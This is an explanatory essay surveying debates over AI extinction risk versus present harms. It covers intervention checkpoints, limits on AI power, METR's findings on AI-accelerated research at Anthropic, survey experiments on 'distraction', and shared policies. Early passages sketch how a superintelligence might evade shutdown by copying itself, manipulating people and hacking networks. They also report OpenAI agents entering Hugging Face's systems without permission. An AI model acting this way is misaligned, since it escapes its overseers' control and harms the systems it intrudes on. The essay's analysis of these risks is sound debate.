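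The argument has five main checkpoints where people can intervene to prevent the catastrophe: building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving the system access to weapons, and deciding whether to switch it off.

The people who asked for a pause in 2023 could accept most of this. The disagreement is about whether people would act in time.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of the checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system beforehand and agree not to build it.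 New models have surprised their developers before, and no leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023.

The paper's reply about the late checkpoints relies heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain, which includes persuasion and planning. A system like that would probably get past human guards, but one that was superhuman at mathematics and programming and still needed people to build its chip factories might not. The reply about the early checkpoint is stronger because it requires only uncertainty and competition between companies, and both already exist. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning.

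The July attack was a small test of Schmidt's question. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. People did notice and intervene, as Schmidt expected, but OpenAI did so a week after the attack had ended. That delay could have mattered much more if the agents had been doing something irreversible.

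### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reason to expect people to stay in control. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the world. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to change how they work before they can use those products. Organisations make these changes slowly where mistakes could be serious.

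Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, a program that can design an excellent electricity grid has no control over a real one until somebody connects it. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will become powerful whatever we do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining power, using measures that engineers already apply to other technology, such as restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs.

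They don't find the story of King Midas very worrying either. An organisation is unlikely to put a system in charge of something important until it has worked well on less important tasks, and a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from a high test score that an AI could take over. It is less reassuring about agents that can break into computers, because hacking can give them power that nobody granted. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's permission. But their access was temporary and didn't let them run an electricity grid or a factory, so the incident doesn't refute the argument.

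The argument also depends on organisations keeping the restrictions even when removing them would save money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution in areas where errors are expensive, and the history of other technologies partly supports this. But Knight Capital's controls failed even though it worked in such an area.

### AI that speeds up AI research

People need time to notice problems and build controls. They would have less of it if AI began to speed up its own development, as I. J. Good predicted.

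*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a November 2025 preprint by El Louadi, argues that nobody had observed Good's process in the sixty years since he described it. People had designed every major advance of the previous three years, and performance had risen smoothly with computing power. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The test scores are poor evidence of diminishing returns, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent.

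El Louadi's data end in the third quarter of 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the following year. According to Mother Jones, four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They saw staff surveys, computing data and scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews.

Their main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times, according to the summary thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described.) On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to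 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On that estimate, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used its best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

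KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but there were signs that it might soon. If METR is right, El Louadi's claim that nobody had seen autonomous self-improvement was still true a year later, but the progress he had described was no longer steady.

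Human inventions can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models first appeared during METR's earlier comparison period, so their arrival can't easily explain a further doubling, though later improvements to them might partly explain it. METR also warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

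### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

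Critics have good reason to be suspicious. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, the public learned that the company's technology was advancing twice as fast as before, but couldn't see METR's reasons for believing it. Mother Jones reports that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation, and that one of the report's co-authors declined a job offer the company made during the project. AI companies give METR access to their models but don't pay it.

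The cuts are a reason to give the estimate less weight, but they aren't good evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. METR also examined a risk report that Anthropic published in August and, according to KSL, found that the public version understated the acceleration. A company trying to make its technology look more alarming would have overstated it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

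OpenAI published richer data of its own in November. According to Mother Jones, the data showed only a small increase in the rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one, though OpenAI's researchers found AI help very valuable. Anthropic may have accelerated more than OpenAI, or its index may exaggerate the change. Until other researchers can compare the underlying data, the claim that AI research has doubled in speed applies at most to one company.

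Even a real doubling would not establish that Good's process had begun. Suppose a given amount of progress used to take 12 months. If AI permanently halves that time, four such steps take 24 months. If each step also halves the time needed for the next one, the four steps take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, a total of 11.25 months, and further steps would never bring the total to 12. In real research, limits such as the time needed to run experiments or build more chips would stop the steps from shrinking indefinitely. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said that it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

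thezvi thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and that everyone would then probably die. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told readers that systems emerging from such a process could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower humanity. These are forecasts about the later steps towards extinction, and METR's estimate of how fast models are improving on well-specified tasks doesn't test them. Mother Jones reports that Cotra herself thinks the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

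## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Forecasts of extinction rest on thin evidence, but there is plenty of evidence that AI systems already hurt people. Critics usually have cases like these in mind:

- In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with, because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's security video.
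- In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which deepfakes posed as senior colleagues.
- In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the site removed it.
- *TIME* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.
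- Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before local officials gave it an air-pollution permit.
- Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and say the chatbot encouraged him.
- The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites reports by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and often bombed them at home with their families. The army has denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists.

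Face-recognition software and Lavender aren't language models, and nobody expects either to take over the world. The critics complain that people like Williams get less help because others worry about extinction.

### How the distraction is supposed to work

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this argument in Undark in 2023. He thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere. He agreed that society could in theory deal with both extinction risk and present harms, but wrote that "money and attention are finite" and that the signatories had asked for extinction risk to be a priority. He also argued that action against extinction would probably consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, which would cost companies far less than repairing the damage AI does to workers and the environment.

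Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects that the focus on extinction discounts the suffering of less privileged people. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe are already at risk. She argues that waiting for a threat that also affects the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person".

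The Nation adds that people who fear losing control of AI may overlook the harm it can do when it works as intended. According to Abraham's reports, Lavender did what the army wanted. Research on keeping AI under human control would not have protected the families in those houses, and might have made the tool more useful to the people who chose the targets.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their version has two premises:

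1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of extinction warnings has to reject one of the premises. Swoboda and colleagues attack both.

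**Hype and investment.** Investment in generative AI grew at the same time as the warnings, increasing almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023 to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, because its success attracted investors and frightened people. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on current problems.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation can draw attention away from present harms, but they blame the executives' money and power rather than the fear of extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also had great influence over policy, though they usually played risks down. Many academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the AI executives.

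**Steering discussion towards the future.** Companies evidently do talk about present harms that damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in February 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. That year, whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting safety risks, which would be odd for a company that wanted everyone to discuss danger. Swoboda and colleagues also think that frightening people about the future could easily backfire and bring more regulation now.

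**Laws about future AI.** In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk. He objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. A person who starts to worry about AI may worry about more of its effects. They concede some trade-offs, however. For example, removing prejudice from training data makes sense as a remedy for discrimination, but someone who fears an AI takeover may think it useless.

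These objections show convincingly that critics haven't proved cause and effect. They show less convincingly that no distraction occurs, because most of the evidence consists of single episodes. For example, a Californian veto in 2024 does little to explain why the EU decided in 2026 to postpone its rules on AI uses such as hiring.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct test so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

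The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause various problems, or to be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about the two separately. In June they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions.

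Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the last, though the evidence was weaker when the last experiment used a ten-point scale. For the distraction argument, the important results are the changes that the same headlines made to people's views of present harms:

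| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.005) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

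A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if all were false, so they adjusted the p values upwards. The table gives the adjusted values.

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. If reading about extinction made people forget about discrimination and job losses, we would expect mostly decreases.

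The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance. It deserves attention because it fits the critics' worry that people who read about the end of humanity may then find a biased hiring program less serious. But the result did not recur in June, when the rating rose slightly. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points, which would be small even if it were real. The experiments also differed, since half of the May participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. The text is more careful and reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

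Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm means human extinction. Perhaps they didn't take the extreme scenarios literally.

The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show the effects of reading such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every problem nine out of ten, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose which problems to work on.

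Narayanan had once accepted the distraction argument. In response to the paper, he publicly admitted that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinion from the work of groups that try to influence policy, and didn't think distraction had happened among those groups either. His reason was that campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risks had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

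### Laws, searches and grants

Before these experiments, the main evidence came from an analysis that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, published in late 2023. He examined whether attention to present harms changed after extinction became a prominent subject in the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his analysis.

Besides Biden's order, Grunewald pointed to bills on deepfakes, privacy, elections and workers' rights that members of Congress from both parties had introduced. The British AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. More than a hundred organisations, including trade unions, had complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the people most affected by AI. Grunewald replied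 that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, as climate summits focus on warming rather than local habitat loss.

He also compared Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity normally varies, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3, and searches for Bender rose by 0.4. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation assumes that nothing else affected both sets of searches, which is almost certainly false, since a single news story can mention extinction and quote Bender.

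Funding for organisations that work on present harms did not suddenly collapse after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so the August grants may reflect what the foundation thought before the statement. The organisations might also have received more if extinction had never come up.

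### Which warnings move people to act

A message test suggests that most people don't find extinction a gripping subject, as they should if it drew public attention away from everything else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

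Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method prevents people from praising every message. It also makes the scores relative, so a message can come last and still persuade some people.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which contradicts the paper's claim that it performed worst in every demographic group.

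The researchers work for organisations that take the danger of extinction seriously, so they would have had little reason to invent this result. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about things unlike anything in their own lives. They also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on Adam Raine's suicide. The extinction statement and the British summit had produced no comparable rise.

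This counts against the distraction argument, at least as a claim about the public, because a story about one boy apparently raised interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction. Public opinion may have changed since. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 per cent of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Coxon's thread reached an enormous audience in September 2026. The message test, though, was about acting on a threat, which is different from believing that it is likely.

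Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that people who fear catastrophe campaign on jobs and children, hoping to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Critics may well dislike being recruited for this purpose, but such campaigns would bring more attention to present harms.

### What a better test would measure

The distraction argument is mostly about institutions. Calo worried about money and policy, and the *Nature* editors worried about who dominates the debate. Opinion surveys don't measure how legislators spend their time, who receives research grants, what newspapers print or whom officials invite to speak.

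A researcher could measure how attention shifts between present harms and catastrophic risks. She might have assistants classify each minute of parliamentary hearings in several countries, using the transcripts, as being about present harms, catastrophic risks or both, and record who the witnesses were. She could classify newspaper articles and descriptions of public grants in the same way, then compare the months before and after a sudden rise in talk of extinction, such as the one that followed the statement of May 2023.

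Anyone measuring whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms would have to record amounts of attention as well as shares. Suppose a committee used to spend 10 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it spends 30 hours on AI, 12 of them on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent, but they get two more hours than before. A critic and a defender of the warnings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about distraction, depending on whether they counted shares or hours.

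It is hard to work out what would have happened without the warnings. One solution is to use unrelated news, as the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did in a 2007 study of disasters abroad. They found that American news programmes covered a disaster less if it happened during the Olympic Games, and that the US government was then less likely to send relief. If some extinction warnings came out during an election or a war and others in a quiet week, a researcher could compare what happened to present harms after each. The Olympic study also supports Calo's general point, because it shows that competition for attention can deprive people of help they need.

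### Present, certain and severe

The disagreement involves three questions: when the harm happens, how sure we are of it, and how bad it would be. "Present harms versus future risks" is a poor description because it combines them, and a harm that comes sooner isn't always more certain or less severe.

| Harm | When | How certain | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Now | Documented | Serious for one person and his family |
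| Loss of jobs for beginners | Partly now | Disputed | Serious for many, but reversible |
| An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help | Possibly soon | Uncertain | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Takeover by a machine | Unknown | Very disputed | Everyone |

If astronomers were certain that an asteroid would destroy the Earth in 30 years, probably no critic would call it a distraction. Several of the people who fear extinction from AI think it is only a few years away, and they don't worry about it because it lies in the future. The two sides disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight to give a terrible outcome that may never happen. Evidence about the likelihood would do more to settle this than another argument about distraction.

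The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also questions the division between present harms and existential risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts "decisive" with "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, like a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption make each other worse. Society gradually becomes less able to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

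Deepfakes could lead people in a country to distrust every official announcement, while unemployment empties the treasury and hospitals and power stations come to depend on software that criminals can easily break into. A cyberattack that would have caused a week of disruption ten years earlier might then be disastrous, because nobody would believe the emergency instructions and the state couldn't pay for repairs. If Kasirzadeh is right, somebody who works on fraud or surveillance may be reducing existential risk without thinking about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues mention a similar view, held by people who expect AI's existing problems to gradually worsen into a disaster.

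One reason for caution about this theory is that many present harms don't obviously lead towards collapse. Robert Williams's arrest was a serious injustice, but societies have survived many unjust arrests. The theory is also hard to test, since almost any bad trend could be a step towards a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Whittaker might also object that it could again make the suffering of marginalised people matter only when it endangers everyone else.

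### Autonomous weapons and the safety researchers

In September 2026 Gebru named autonomous weapons as the harm that people neglect when they talk about extinction. The journalist Kelsey Piper and Alex Turner were among those who replied. Turner fits Gebru's argument poorly, because he worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years and quit over autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon confirmed in early May that Google had agreed to supply AI for what it called lawful operational use. According to The Free Press Journal's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, the contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Around 600 employees had signed a petition against classified work. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight methods. Hassabis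 passed it to policy staff, but nobody acted on it before Google signed. Turner left, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account in July.

Other people concerned with extinction have also worked on the dangers of autonomous weapons, so it is wrong to say that those who warn of extinction ignore this harm. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter against such weapons in 2015, eight years before its letter on pausing AI. Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 was partly about autonomous weapons.

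The behavior of the field's leaders is better evidence for Gebru's view. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and he runs the laboratory whose technology Google sold without enforceable limits. Turner, a safety researcher, seems to make Gebru's complaint about his own colleagues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He describes trying to get famous researchers at a conference on safe and ethical AI to take a stand, and he titles one section "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI".

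Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also left DeepMind over its military work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her reasons with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. The contrast fits Liguori but not Turner, who had spent years on AI safety and resigned over a present harm.

### Price's answer to the *Nature* editors

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the critics misunderstand risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers the 2023 *Nature* editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

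Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed all seven crew members. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophe of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. AI might put eight billion people at risk, so Price wants a stricter standard. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit.

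Price therefore thinks that dismissing the danger requires being almost certain it isn't real, while investigating it requires only a plausible case. He considers it close to reckless that the editors called warnings "fearmongering" when leading scientists disagree about the danger.

One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. The arithmetic supports him. If the chance of extinction were 0.38 per cent, superforecasters' median estimate for this century, the expected number of deaths would be about 30 million, compared with 800 if the chance were one in ten million.

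This is a strong argument against ignoring the danger, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget. A large expected loss is a reason to spend money only if the spending reduces it. Calo's sarcastic list of white papers and workshops expresses his doubt that the money would buy any safety. Critics can also say that nobody knows whether the right figure is nearer 0.38 per cent or one in ten million, a difference that changes the expected loss by a factor of about 38,000.

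Price thinks that studying only present harms or only extinction risks would handicap us, because the same institutions will have to govern both and decisions made now may limit what is possible later. He calls the quarrel between the camps an unnecessary distraction.

### Policies that serve both concerns

Laws that give outside auditors access to AI systems could help with both kinds of danger. Auditors need that access to test for racial bias and for signs that a model deceives its developers, but companies would rather keep their systems private. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, and the people who called that year for a pause in training the most powerful models also wanted independent audits of those models.

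Incident reports are useful for the same reason. Aviation became safer partly because airlines and pilots report failures that didn't kill anyone, so that others can learn from them. But lawmakers have to decide what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 covers events such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. It wouldn't cover an arrest like Williams's. So the two camps can both support incident reporting and still disagree about which incidents must be reported.

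Liability, the duty to pay for damage, is a better deterrent against present harms than against extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses executives of promoting self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. If courts made companies pay whenever a faulty system caused someone to lose a job or a home, the companies would have a good reason to test their systems properly. Liability could still help prevent extinction indirectly, because a company that has to pay for a small loss of control will try harder to prevent a large one.

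### Where the two compete

Releasing a model openly lets anyone download and change it. People who study present harms can examine it for bias without asking its maker, and poorer countries and small firms don't have to depend on a few American companies. But for someone who fears engineered pandemics, the release may be a disaster, because users can remove the safety training and nobody can take the model back.

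The computer scientist Sara Hooker favors access to AI models. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, an interview from September 2026, she says that calls to slow down are also about who decides the pace, and that a few large companies expect everyone else to accept their decision. She thinks a slowdown would be largely cosmetic because capable models are already in circulation. That is a good argument against expecting too much from a pause, but it doesn't show that releasing a more dangerous model would make no difference. Open release can also worsen present harms, since people use downloadable image generators to make deepfake pornography. Campaigners against present harms therefore have reasons to disagree about open release.

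Extinction risk and present harms compete most clearly for research budgets. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, when the government was worried about catastrophic risks. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said that it would focus on the most serious risks, especially those to security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Bias is one of the critics' main concerns, so this statement is better evidence of distraction than anything in the opinion experiments.

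It is still imperfect evidence, because the government gave national security as its reason, not extinction. The government also announced a team to study crimes committed with AI, including fraud and the production of child abuse images, so it kept working on some present harms and dropped others. Gebru has noticed the same shift elsewhere. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports a CNN interview in which she said that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and of rivalry between states draws attention from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. If she is right, competition with China could push discrimination off the agenda even if everyone stopped talking about extinction.
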